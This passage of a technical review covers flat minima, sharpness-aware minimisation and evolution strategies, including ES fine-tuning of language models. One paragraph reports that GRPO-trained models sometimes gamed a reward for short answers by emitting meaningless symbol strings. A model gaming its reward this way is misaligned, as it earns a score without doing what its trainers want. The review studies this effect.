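| ReLUs with biases and layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum. The simplified layer normalisation used here rescales the vector of hidden outputs to length 1.

In networks without biases, a low trace forces the weights to be small. Wen and colleagues prove that the test loss of the flattest networks is then at most about d/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples.

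Biases let a network memorise the data without any increase in sharpness. The experiments used d = 30 and n = 100. Suppose a neuron computes x·xᵢ − 28, where xᵢ is a training input. It outputs 2 when x equals xᵢ and 0 for every other input, because a single mismatch lowers x·xᵢ from 30 to 28. A network with one such neuron per training example can fit all 100 examples while outputting 0 for the other billion or so possible inputs.

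This network can be as flat as any that fits the data. For a network with zero training loss,

trace(H) = (2/n) · (sum of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² over the training examples)

where ∇f(xᵢ) lists the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. If only one neuron is active on an example, with output a and outgoing weight v, then ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² is a² + v²(d + 1). The product av has to equal the right answer, 1 or −1, so the smallest possible value is 2√(d + 1), and rescaling the neuron achieves it. Wen and colleagues prove that spreading the work over several neurons cannot reduce it further.

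The formula depends only on the training inputs, so a neuron that responds to one input in a billion counts the same as one that responds to a quarter of them. A network of four neurons, one for each combination of the first two entries, solves the task perfectly and has the same trace as the memorising network, about 22.3.

At the flattest scaling, the squared weights add up to about 113,000 in the memorising network and 68 in the four-neuron network. The example refutes the claim that flatness alone guarantees generalisation, but it doesn't conflict with the PAC-Bayes bound, which also depends on the norm of the weights.

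In the experiment with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent but generalised much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs. However, only the gradient descent run included a penalty on large weights. This penalty favours the four-neuron solution, so it may explain part of the difference.

With layer normalisation, the flattest networks again include some that generalise perfectly and some that only memorise the training data, yet networks trained with SAM generalised almost perfectly. A preference for low sharpness cannot explain this, because both kinds are equally flat. Something else about the training must have favoured the better kind, but Wen and colleagues do not identify what.

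### Flat minima of convex losses

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, prove similar failures for convex losses. A convex loss surface is a single bowl, possibly with a flat floor, so every local minimum is also a global one. Their definition of flatness is very strict: the loss must be exactly zero everywhere within some distance R of the minimum. Even so, a flat minimum can have a high test loss. The construction works as follows:

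1. Each example is a random list of zeros and ones with 2ⁿ entries, where n is the number of training examples. Every entry has its own weight, which affects the loss on an example only if the entry is 1.
2. A given entry is 0 in all n training examples with probability 1/2ⁿ. Because there are 2ⁿ entries, the chance that at least one of them is always 0 is over 63 per cent.
3. The training loss does not depend on that entry's weight. Setting the weight to 1 and the others to 0 therefore gives a flat minimum.
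4. In new data, the entry is 1 half the time, and the weight then causes a loss. The average test loss is at least 1/16, however many training examples there are.

The model also has one weight that affects every example. Moving it to the edge of its flat range gives a sharp minimum with zero test loss. The minimum in step 3 is flat only because the training data contain no information about the weight in question.

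This construction also has flat minima that generalise well, so an algorithm might still find a good one. Schliserman and colleagues therefore analyse sharpness-aware gradient descent, an idealised form of SAM that finds the exact point of highest loss within the radius ρ and uses the gradient there. They change the entries to 1 or −1 and make the loss depend only on weights whose product with their entry is positive. Some entry is then likely to be 1 in every training example.

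Training starts with all weights at zero, where both training and test loss are zero, so ordinary gradient descent stays there. Sharpness-aware gradient descent computes its gradient at a distance ρ from the current weights, outside the flat region. A positive weight on this entry would raise the loss there, so the update makes the weight negative. The negative weight doesn't raise the training loss, but it causes a loss on new examples in which the entry is −1. The problem contains many copies of each weight, and every step shifts a new copy in the same way. Ten thousand shifts of 0.005, each to a different copy, move the weights a total distance of 0.5. After T steps with learning rate η, the test loss is of order η²(ρ − R)²T, which can be large even though the algorithm has reached a flat minimum.

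SAM can end at a minimum that isn't flat. The loss max(0, w)²/2 is zero for all negative w and rises for positive w. If SAM starts at w = 0, the gradient is zero and SAM never moves, although w = −0.5 is a flat minimum. Any gradient method would stop there too, so we can learn little from this example about SAM in practice. In a more complicated problem, SAM's fixed-length perturbation magnifies a tiny slope at the start, and the steps that follow lead towards a solution with a high test loss.

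We can infer little from these results about how often SAM fails on real networks, whose losses are not convex. With 100 training examples, the construction needs about 10³⁰ weights. In the problem for sharpness-aware gradient descent, several directions are equally bad, and the proof assumes that the algorithm always picks the harmful one. Schliserman and colleagues stress that they describe a worst case. Their results show that flat minima are not guaranteed to generalise, even for well-behaved losses. A general guarantee would need further assumptions about the data, the model or the algorithm.

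They also prove upper bounds on the test loss of both methods. When the number of steps equals the number of training examples, n, these bounds match the one for ordinary gradient descent only if ρ is at most roughly 1/n. For 50,000 examples that is 0.00002, far below the usual 0.05.

### Why SAM can stop short of a minimum

A fixed perturbation radius can also prevent SAM from converging. With the loss w²/2, a learning rate of 1 and a starting point of w = 2, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. SAM with a radius of ρ = 0.1 computes its gradient at 2.1 and lands at −0.1. It next computes the gradient at −0.2 and lands at 0.1, then alternates between −0.1 and 0.1 forever.

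Adly and Le (2026), in *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, call this limit a stationarity floor. If the curvature is at most L, they guarantee that the length of SAM's gradient will get arbitrarily close to Lρ, but not that it will get any smaller. The example shows that no better general guarantee is possible. Si and Yun had already shown that a fixed radius leaves such an error. Adly and Le extend the result to perturbations of length ρ‖g‖^(1−α), which shrink as the gradient g shrinks. The floor is then (Lρ)^(1/α), which is still above zero. In the example, it falls from 0.1 for ordinary SAM (α = 1) to 0.01 for α = ½.

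Their remedy is to cap the perturbation at a fixed fraction α of ‖g‖/L, where g is the gradient and L is an upper limit on the curvature, so that the perturbation shrinks to zero near a minimum. On a non-convex function of five variables, gradient descent reduced the size of the gradient to below 10⁻¹⁰ after 154 gradient computations, and the capped method with α = ½ took 273. After 20,001 computations, ordinary SAM still had a gradient of size 0.007, though its loss was only about two millionths above the best known value. The cap requires a value for L, which is rarely available for a large network.

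The floor probably matters less when the learning rate falls during training. In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) calculate that on a quadratic loss SAM ends up at a distance of ηρλmax/(2 − ηλmax) from the minimum. In the example above, this distance is 0.1 for a learning rate of 1 and 0.005 for a learning rate of 0.1.

### Which curvature SAM reduces

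According to the same analysis, SAM flattens the solution because it never settles. The minima of a large network often form a connected valley, along which the loss stays constant while the curvature varies. SAM first descends to within a distance of order ηρ of the valley floor. If it uses the whole training set at every step, its jumps across the valley gradually line up with the direction of greatest curvature. The gradients at the perturbed points then push the weights slowly along the valley, towards a lower λmax. This drift takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps, which is 4,000 for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05.

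Adly and Le's cap might therefore remove the drift toward flatter minima along with the floor, because the perturbation that drives it would vanish near the valley. They do not claim that their method finds flatter minima.

When SAM perturbs the weights separately for each example, it lowers the trace of the Hessian instead of λmax. Near a perfect fit, the loss on a single example curves in only one direction, so the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian equals the trace. Averaging these traces over the examples gives the trace for the whole training set.

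Wen and colleagues illustrate the difference with the loss F₁·x₃² + F₂·x₄², where F₁ and F₂ depend on x₁ and x₂, and F₁ is always larger. The loss is zero wherever x₃ = x₄ = 0, and F₁ and F₂ determine the curvature there. Full-batch SAM moved to the zero-loss point where F₁ was smallest, while SAM using one example at a time moved to the point where F₁ + F₂ was smallest. Gradient descent on the loss at SAM's perturbed point, including the derivative term that SAM omits, moved to where F₂ was smallest, so it reduced the smaller curvature rather than the larger one.

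This last result may explain why Foret and colleagues got a higher test error when they included the omitted term. But the proof assumes full-batch gradients and a very small radius, and their experiment used neither.

The analysis also suggests why small groups of examples work better. The trace determines the average sharpness in the PAC-Bayes bound, so SAM with one example at a time targets the bound more directly than full-batch SAM. But the proofs do not cover groups of intermediate size, such as the 32 images used in the original CIFAR experiments.

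All this concerns how SAM flattens a solution, and the four-variable example has no test data. To learn whether either kind of curvature matters for generalisation, researchers would have to compare networks with the same trace but different λmax, or with the same λmax but different traces.

### Sparse coefficients and low-rank features

Another explanation is that SAM tends to find simple solutions. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan, 2024) cites a 2022 result by Andriushchenko and Flammarion on diagonal linear networks, the models from the previous section whose coefficients are products of weights. In these networks, SAM with one example at a time tends to find sparser solutions, with fewer non-zero coefficients, than full-batch SAM does.

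In this model, however, sparsity is hard to separate from flatness. Reducing average sharpness favours a few non-zero coefficients, while reducing worst-case sharpness favours many coefficients of similar size. Flatness could therefore explain the sparsity result if SAM reduced average sharpness when using one example at a time and worst-case sharpness when using the full batch.

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) measured the rank of the features in trained networks, defined as the number of principal components (independent directions of variation) needed to account for 99 per cent of a layer's variance. SAM lowered this rank in nearly all the networks they tested. Halfway through the layers of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, for example, the rank was 412 with ordinary training and 346 with SAM. The one exception among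 the ImageNet models was an MLP-Mixer, where the rank three-quarters of the way through the layers rose from 301 to 477. In a simple two-layer network, the rank fell largely because SAM switched off many ReLUs entirely.

Two findings suggest that low-rank features are a side effect of SAM and not the cause of its gains. As the radius increased, the rank kept falling, but the test error fell at first and then rose. Andriushchenko and colleagues also forced networks to have low-rank features without SAM, and this did not improve generalisation on natural data.

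### Noisy labels

Flatness at the end of training cannot explain SAM's large gains on noisy labels, because test accuracy peaks partway through and then falls as the network starts to fit the wrong labels. Baek and colleagues therefore looked at how SAM changes the individual updates. The gradient for one example is the product of two parts:

- **The error factor** measures how far the prediction is from the given label. With two classes, its size is the probability that the model assigns to the other label.
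- **The output derivatives** measure how much the network's output changes with each weight.

In a linear model, the output derivatives are the inputs, so SAM can change only the error factor. Suppose the perturbation lowers every example's score for its given label by 1. For a well-fitted example with a score of 3, the error factor rises from 0.047 to 0.119, which multiplies the example's influence by 2.5. For a badly fitted example with a score of −3, the factor rises only from 0.953 to 0.982. Models tend to fit correctly labelled examples first, so SAM helps those examples keep their influence for longer.

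Baek and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in a deep network by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent of the labels wrong. They applied SAM's perturbation image by image, either to both parts of the gradient or to only one. The table gives the best test accuracy during training, in per cent.

| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.48 |
| SAM on the error factor only | 54.13 |
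| SAM on the output derivatives only | 69.17 |
| Full SAM | 69.47 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty on the last layer's weights and inputs | 60.8 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the output derivatives, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion had attributed it to the error factor. All three SAM versions used the radius that worked best for full SAM, so the error factor might have contributed more at a different radius.

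Baek and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network, in which applying SAM to the output derivatives works approximately like a penalty on the hidden activations and the last layer's weights. The penalty keeps the outputs small, which prevents the loss on correctly labelled examples from vanishing and so preserves their influence. The last row of the table shows a test of this explanation on the ResNet-18, where a penalty of this kind produced about half of SAM's gain.

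This account overlaps with the flatness account. In the two-layer linear network, SAM's extra term reduces the length of the output derivatives, ‖∇f‖. In the formula from the 2023 study by Wen and colleagues, the same quantity determines the trace of the Hessian once a network fits its data perfectly. The two accounts differ mainly in timing. The accuracy peak shows that, with noisy labels, the benefit comes well before the network reaches a minimum.

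The penalty explains much less of SAM's advantage when the labels are correct. Adding it to ordinary training raised accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, whereas SAM raised it by 8.

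## Evolution strategies and black-box search over numbers

SAM needs gradients to find its perturbation and to update the weights. A black-box search only records the loss of each candidate, but it can still favour flat regions. Some evolution strategies do so without an added penalty.

### Averaging over a cloud of candidates

The evolution strategy (ES) in most of the neural-network studies below keeps a single list of weights, w. At each step it makes N noisy copies, w + σεᵢ, where every entry of εᵢ is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It measures the loss of each copy, discards the copies and moves w:

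new w = w − (η/(Nσ)) · (sum of L(w + σεᵢ) · εᵢ)

Suppose there is one weight, w, and two perturbed copies of it, with ε = 1 and ε = −1, whose losses are 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying each loss by its ε and adding the results gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so w moves in the negative direction, towards the copy with the lower loss.

On average, this update follows the slope of the smoothed loss, which is the mean loss of the noisy copies:

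mean of L(w + σε) ≈ L(w) + ½·σ²·trace(H)

The last term is the average sharpness. An ES therefore minimises the training loss plus a sharpness penalty, and σ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, a loss curve might have a sharp minimum with loss 0 and curvature 100, and a flat one with loss 0.1 and curvature 1. With σ = 0.1, the average loss is 0.5 at the sharp minimum and 0.105 at the flat one, so the flat one is better. With σ = 0.01, the averages are 0.005 and about 0.1, so the sharp one is better. The two averages are equal at σ ≈ 0.045.

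We can't predict from these averages which minimum the search will reach. If the curvature is the same throughout a valley, smoothing raises the whole valley by the same amount and leaves its slope unchanged. The noise pushes w towards flatter ground only where the curvature varies, or where some copies land in another valley.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, studied this push in a closely related method that compares the losses at w + σε and w − σε. Their test function, (y·z − 1)²/2, extends the two-weight network from the section on rescaling by replacing w₁ and w₂ with lists of 100 weights each. The trace of its Hessian is ‖y‖² + ‖z‖², which among the minima is smallest when the two lists are equal. Gradient descent left the trace almost unchanged, while the noisy method with σ = 0.1 reduced it. In the limit of small steps, the expected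 difference between ‖y‖² and ‖z‖² shrinks at a rate of 2σ². With a learning rate of 0.01, it halves about every 3,500 steps for σ = 0.1 and every 350,000 steps for σ = 0.01.

Adding Gaussian noise of equal size to every weight has the same scale problem as SAM's ball. The networks (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make the same predictions, but with σ = 0.1 their smoothed losses are 0.01 and 0.50, so an ES would waste steps moving from the second to the first.

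Zhang and colleagues also prove that their method reaches approximately flat minima of convex losses, though the test function above is not convex. The number of steps in their guarantee grows with the fourth power of the number of weights, so the guarantee is of little use for large networks. But their estimate of the trace fell when they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model.

### Simulated walkers that tolerate noise

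Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) argued in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that the size of the noise in an evolution strategy (ES) changes what the method optimises. In code, an ES looks much like a finite-difference method, which estimates a slope by making tiny changes to the weights and measuring how the score responds. Some researchers had treated ES as only a way of approximating the gradient.

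The first experiments used two-dimensional landscapes in which a higher score is better. One was a smooth hill with a hole at the top where the score was zero. With σ = 0.16, the ES settled in the middle of the hole, because most of its copies landed on the high ground around it. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge, as a finite-difference method did. On another landscape, the score rose along a path that steadily narrowed. An ES with σ = 0.12 could not follow the path far, because too many copies fell off the sides, but the finite-difference method reached the end.

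The main experiment used a simulated humanoid robot that had to learn to walk. Its controller was a network with about 167,000 weights. Lehman and colleagues trained ten controllers with each of three methods, stopping when the score was about 6,000:

- **An ES** with σ = 0.02.
- **A genetic algorithm**, which mutated the weights with the same kind of noise but selected controllers by their own scores. It needed a much smaller σ of 0.00224, because larger mutations ruined too many offspring.
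- **TRPO**, a reinforcement-learning method that follows gradients and adds no noise to the weights.

They then made 1,000 noisy copies of each controller with σ = 0.02 and ran every copy 100 times. They measured robustness as the median score of the copies divided by the original's score. The ES controllers were significantly more robust than the others (p < 0.01), even when the genetic algorithm's controllers were perturbed with only the smaller noise from their own training.

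This is good evidence that an ES finds solutions that tolerate noise in a network of realistic size. But the test used the same noise as the ES's training, so the ES was the only method tested on what it had optimised. TRPO never perturbs the weights, yet its controllers were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's, so noisy training is not the only source of robustness. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether the robust controllers would cope better with other disturbances, such as noise in the environment.

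*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) disputes the contrast between evolution strategies (ES) and finite differences in the title of Lehman and colleagues' paper. If all the random perturbations have nearly the same length, finite differences with steps of that length give the same update as an ES with enough perturbed copies. The preference for robust regions therefore comes from large perturbations, not from anything unique to ES. Lehman and colleagues agree that an ES with a small σ behaves like an ordinary gradient method.

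### Survival of the flattest

Biologists studied a similar effect earlier. Suppose one organism makes ten copies of itself per generation and another makes eight. At a low mutation rate, harmful mutations spoil 1 per cent of the first organism's copies and none of the second's, so the first leaves more working copies (9.9 against 8). At a higher rate, they spoil half of the first organism's copies but only a tenth of the second's, so the second leaves more (7.2 against 5).

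Wilke and colleagues demonstrated this in 2001 with Avida, a virtual world in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes the experiment, which used pairs of organisms with a common ancestor, one adapted to a low mutation rate and the other to a high one. The organisms adapted to low rates were fitter when mutations were rare, but those adapted to high rates were more robust to mutation and won the competition once the mutation rate was high enough. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest".

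*Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* describes a critical mutation rate above which a population can no longer stay on a high, narrow peak but can stay on a lower, flatter one. This rate plays the same role as σ ≈ 0.045 in the example with two minima. The effect also appears in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, where lethal mutations became rarer over time, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common.

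Ordinary genetic algorithms may show this effect only weakly. Many copy their best candidates unchanged into the next generation, so a candidate on a narrow peak can survive however badly its offspring do. Lehman and colleagues note that high mutation rates favour robust solutions in algorithms that don't do this.

*Genetic Algorithms with a Robust Solution Searching Scheme* (Tsutsui and Ghosh, 1997) builds a preference for wide peaks directly into a genetic algorithm. The algorithm adds random noise to a candidate's numbers before scoring it, but the candidate passes its original numbers on to its offspring. A candidate on a narrow peak often gets a poor score, so the population gradually moves to wider peaks. In a large population, selection acts on roughly the mean score under the noise, which is also what an evolution strategy optimises.

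### Robust solutions and new data

Robustness to changes in the solution is useful in itself when the solution will change after the search. For example, the dimensions of a manufactured metal part will differ slightly from those the engineer chose. If these errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the engineer wants to minimise the average loss with σ = 0.1. In the example with two minima, the flat design is the right choice because its average loss is 0.105, compared with 0.5 for the sharp design.

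The weights of a neural network usually stay fixed after training, so tolerance of noise in the weights does not directly benefit its users. A flat minimum with a training loss of 0.1 is then better than a sharp one with a training loss of 0 only if the sharp one has a higher loss on new data. In the shifted-curve picture, this happens when the test loss is shifted sideways by more than about 0.045, the same value at which the two smoothed losses were equal. Using noise to improve generalisation therefore amounts to guessing how far the loss surface will shift, and the earlier experiments showed that this shift can differ between minima.

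The two goals also need different tests. Researchers measure robustness by changing the solution while keeping the task the same, as Lehman and colleagues did, and generalisation by testing the unchanged solution on new examples. The two can diverge badly, as on the hill with a hole, where the centre of the cloud scored zero although its neighbours scored well.

### Language models with billions of weights

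Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with up to eight billion weights using only 30 noisy copies of the model per step. On Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, evolution strategies raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent. The best reinforcement-learning result was 55.1 per cent.

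Qiu and colleagues suggest that averaging over noisy copies also discourages reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its trainers want. They reason that solutions close to a hacked one rarely score well. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for short answers. Models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with the ES never did, even without a penalty. This fits their explanation, but they did not measure flatness, and they say the smoothing hypothesis still lacks direct evidence.

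Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, measured how noise affects models during this kind of training. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 noisy copies of the model per step (σ = 0.001). For much of the training, all 30 copies were worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving.

For example, suppose the model scores 0.80 and two copies with opposite noise score 0.70 and 0.60. Both are worse, but the difference between them shows which direction is better. The algorithm subtracts the mean score, 0.65, before it weights the copies, which removes the drop they share. In a model with seven billion weights, random perturbations differ in length by only about one part in 100,000, so curvature that is equal in all directions lowers every copy's score by almost the same amount.

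Combining the copies also makes the step much safer than moving to any single copy. If the score curves downwards with total curvature trace(Q), the noise lowers the average copy's score by ½·σ²·trace(Q). At Dailey and colleagues' settings, the noise left in the combined update lowers the score by only about 1/120 as much. Their analysis treats the curvature as constant, so its explanation of how the model improves doesn't rely on any pull towards flatter regions.

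The measurements also suggest that the models became sharper. Before fine-tuning, adding noise hardly changed the mean score. After 500 steps, noisy copies on the Sudoku task scored several standard deviations below the model itself. A low starting score leaves less room for noise to reduce it, which may explain part of the change. Still, training with an ES evidently did not keep the model in a region that was flat at the scale of the noise used in training.

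Seeking flatness had little bearing on which σ worked best in these experiments. With σ = 0.0001 or 0.00025, some copies beat the original model, but training made much less progress. Accuracy on a fixed set of puzzles jumps up and down when the weights change even slightly, and small perturbations produced differences too small to stand out from these jumps. Very large perturbations also fail, because curvature then hides which directions are good.

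Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared the solutions of an ES and GRPO on a model with four billion weights. After training on Countdown, the two had similar accuracy, 75.1 and 74.5 per cent, but the ES had moved the weights a distance of 87.3 and GRPO only 1.0. Nearly all of the ES's movement was a random walk. If d weights drift for T steps, with step size α and N copies per step, the expected squared distance is

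α²·d·T/N

With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30, this gives a distance of about 87, almost exactly the measured distance. Accuracy did not dip significantly along the straight line between the two solutions.

A model that can drift so far without losing accuracy must have a very flat surface in most directions. But the ES need not have been searching for flat regions, since a random walk has no preferred direction. *Neural Thickets* (2026) attributes the wide basin around such models to their original training and their large number of weights.

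Flatness on one task also does not guarantee flatness on another. After Hoy and colleagues trained the model on four tasks in turn, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the ES but rose to 78.3 per cent with GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, also found that models lost earlier abilities and linked this to the ES's much larger updates. But on a test of following instructions, Hoy and colleagues' ES model improved by 2.2 points, while the GRPO model lost 1.3.

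### Guarding against the worst nearby distribution

An ES penalises average sharpness. Ye, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Black-Box Optimization*, carry over SAM's worst case as well. Their method, SABO, searches with a Gaussian distribution that has an adjustable mean μ and an adjustable variance for each number. It minimises the highest average loss of any Gaussian whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current one is at most ρ². Each step works as follows:

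1. Draw candidates from the current Gaussian and measure their losses.
2. Use these losses to estimate which change in the mean and variances would raise the average loss fastest.
3. Shift the Gaussian in that direction, up to the limit set by ρ.
4. Draw new candidates from the shifted Gaussian and estimate the gradient there.
5. Apply this gradient to the original Gaussian.

In one dimension, if only the mean moves, it can shift by up to √2·ρσ. For σ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the shift is 0.14. This raises the worst average loss from 0.5 to 1.5 for the sharp minimum in the earlier example, and from 0.105 to 0.115 for the flat one. But with σ = 0.01, the sharp minimum is still better, even with the shift. The neighbourhood's size depends on the Gaussian's width, so a fixed ρ covers a smaller region if SABO narrows its search.

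Ye and colleagues prove a generalisation bound for μ, the solution that users deploy. They avoid the gap between noisy and noiseless models in the PAC-Bayes bound by assuming a convex loss, for which the loss at the centre is never above the average around it. This does not hold for the hill with a hole. The bound also includes a term that grows with ρ. For 1,000 training examples and 95 per cent confidence, this term is 0.23 at ρ = 10 and 2.2 at ρ = 100, which is too large to be informative for losses between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues tried values of ρ from 10 to 500 when tuning prompts and from 100 to 5,000 when classifying images.

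The main experiment tuned prompts for RoBERTa. These prompts were lists of numbers that the model takes as input, not written text. SABO searched over 200, 500 or 1,000 numbers, which a fixed random matrix converted into a prompt. The table gives test results for 1,000 numbers, averaged over three runs. CMA-ES is a widely used evolution strategy, and INGO is similar to SABO but without the worst-case step. All figures are accuracy in per cent, except MRPC, which uses the F1 score.

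| Task | No tuning | INGO | CMA-ES | SABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 79.82 | 84.36 | 86.85 | 87.96 |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 89.64 | 89.95 | 90.46 | 91.96 |
| AG's News (topic) | 76.96 | 76.35 | 82.21 | 82.77 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 67.40 | 78.97 | 78.98 | 79.68 |
| RTE (implication) | 51.62 | 53.07 | 52.35 | 53.31 |
| SNLI (implication) | 38.82 | 39.05 | 38.40 | 40.32 |

SABO had the best average in all 18 combinations of task and prompt size, though its lead over the best of the four main competitors was only 0.12 to 2.14 points. It also did best when Ye and colleagues trained a linear classifier on images of clothing with some labels deliberately wrong. With 80 per cent of the labels wrong and 1,000 search dimensions, SABO reached 61.96 per cent accuracy, compared with 41.80 for INGO and 56.60 for the best competitor.

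These are tests of generalisation, since they use new examples and unperturbed solutions, but they do not show that flatness caused the gains. SABO draws two batches of candidates per step, so in 100 steps it made about 20,000 evaluations on the prompt tasks, compared with 10,000 for INGO. Ye and colleagues also tried 16 combinations of settings for SABO and four for INGO. On AG's News, INGO did worse than no tuning at all, which suggests that it may have failed to optimise the prompt. The paper gives neither the training losses nor the sharpness of the final prompts, so SABO may just have fitted the training data better. Running INGO with twice as many candidates and comparing both methods at equal training loss would help to show whether the gains came from flatness or from a better fit.

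## Evolved regression features with a sharpness objective

An evolution strategy adds noise to the weights it searches over, but an evolved formula may have no weights. In the 2024 study behind the opening diabetes example, Zhang and colleagues therefore add noise to each formula's intermediate results. They evolve features, which are new input variables such as x₁ · x₂, for a linear model to use. Their search favours features that keep the model's error low under the noise.

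### Sums and products on the diabetes data

In the diabetes example, products of three variables led to more overfitting than sums. When Zhang and colleagues added noise, the training loss hardly changed for the sums but rose steeply for the products. This is partly because noise changes a product proportionally more than a sum. If three inputs all equal 1 and each receives independent noise of 30 per cent, their sum varies by about 17 per cent and their product by about 54 per cent.

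Sharpness therefore distinguished the two sets, but counting independent features would also have picked out the set more likely to overfit. A weighted total of sums is still a linear function of the original variables, so the 120 possible sums of three different variables from the dataset's ten give a linear model no more freedom than the ten variables alone. The 120 products can give it up to 120 independent features.

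### The evolutionary loop

Each candidate in the population consists of one to ten trees, and each tree computes one feature. The trees combine the original variables through arithmetic and functions such as sine, logarithm, square and maximum. A linear model then multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. The population has 200 candidates and evolves for 100 generations. In each generation, the algorithm goes through these steps:

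1. Fit a linear model to each candidate's features and compute its leave-one-out error.
2. Estimate the candidate's sharpness from ten noisy runs.
3. Choose parents by their errors on individual training examples.
4. Produce 200 offspring by crossover and mutation, and by adding or deleting whole trees.
5. Keep 200 of the 400 parents and offspring, judged on both error and sharpness.

Leave-one-out error is a form of cross-validation. In principle, one removes a training example, fits the linear model to the rest, predicts the missing example, and repeats this for every example. For a linear model there is a shortcut that needs only one fit:

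leave-one-out error on an example = ( residual / (1 − h) )²

The residual is the ordinary prediction error on that example. The leverage, h, measures how strongly the example influences the model's prediction for it. An example with a residual of 0.2 and a leverage of 0.5 has a squared leave-one-out error of 0.16, four times its ordinary squared error of 0.04.

This protects the coefficients from overfitting but not the trees. The formula leaves each example out when it fits the linear model, but evolution has used all the examples to choose the features. Over a run, the search compares about 20,000 candidates on the same data, and some will have a low leave-one-out error by luck. In the experiments, GP that minimised only this error still overfitted, and its test accuracy fell during evolution on two of the four datasets for which the paper plots progress.

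### Noise on every subtree

To estimate sharpness, the algorithm recomputes each feature with noise on the output of every subtree, including single variables. If a subtree outputs ψ, the function above it receives

ψ · (1 + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3

The noise is proportional to the output, much as adaptive SAM perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. For example, the tree (x₁ + x₂) · x₃ outputs 9 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. One noisy run might proceed as follows:

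1. Noise of 10 per cent turns x₁ from 1 into 1.1, and noise of 20 per cent turns x₂ from 2 into 2.4.
2. Their sum is 3.5 instead of 3, and noise of 10 per cent raises it to 3.85.
3. Noise of 20 per cent turns x₃ from 3 into 3.6.
4. The product is 13.86 instead of 9.

The linear model keeps its original coefficients and makes a new prediction from the noisy features. If the right answer is 10 and the model outputs this one feature, the squared error rises from 1 to 14.9.

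Sharpness measured this way depends on how a formula is written as well as what it computes. The trees x · x and square(x) compute the same value, but they respond differently to noise. In x · x, each copy of x receives separate noise and the two errors partly cancel, so the output has a standard deviation of 0.43x². In square(x), a single noisy value is multiplied by itself, and the standard deviation is 0.61x². Extra steps can also add noise. Negating x twice leaves its value unchanged but raises the noise that reaches the next function from 30 to about 54 per cent. This is the GP counterpart of the rescaling problem in neural networks, where two models that make identical predictions can also differ in sharpness.

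### The worst rise for each example

The algorithm runs each candidate ten times with different noise. For every training example, it records the largest rise in squared error over the ten runs, or zero if the error never rises. The candidate's sharpness is the average of these figures, so it corresponds to m-sharpness with m = 1.

The alternative is to average over the examples first and then take the worst run. Suppose there are two training examples and two noisy runs. The first run raises the error by 4 on the first example and by 0 on the second, and the second run does the reverse.

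| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Worst for each example | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Taking the worst rise for each example gives a sharpness of 4, while taking the worst run over the whole batch gives 2. The per-example figure is always at least as high as the batch figure.

Zhang and colleagues found that using the worst rise per example gave significantly better test accuracy than using the worst run over the whole batch on 22 datasets and worse on 5. It was also better than using the plain average over all runs on 23 datasets and worse on 4. Groups of four examples did almost as well as single examples.

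Taking the worst run over the batch gave results statistically indistinguishable from taking the average on 56 of the 58 datasets. This would be expected if every example receives its own noise. With 100 examples, lucky and unlucky draws mostly cancel within a run, so all ten runs have nearly the same average rise and the worst is close to the mean. In contrast, SAM on a neural network searches for a weight change that harms the whole batch, so the comparison is weak evidence about full-batch sharpness in general. The per-example measure also gives larger values, and so a heavier penalty, at the same noise level. A fairer comparison would have tuned the noise separately for each measure.

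### Selection on two objectives

The algorithm chooses parents by lexicase selection, which does not use sharpness. It picks a training example at random, keeps only the candidates whose error on it is close to the best, and repeats this with further examples until one candidate remains. Candidates that do well on unusual examples can become parents even if their average error is mediocre.

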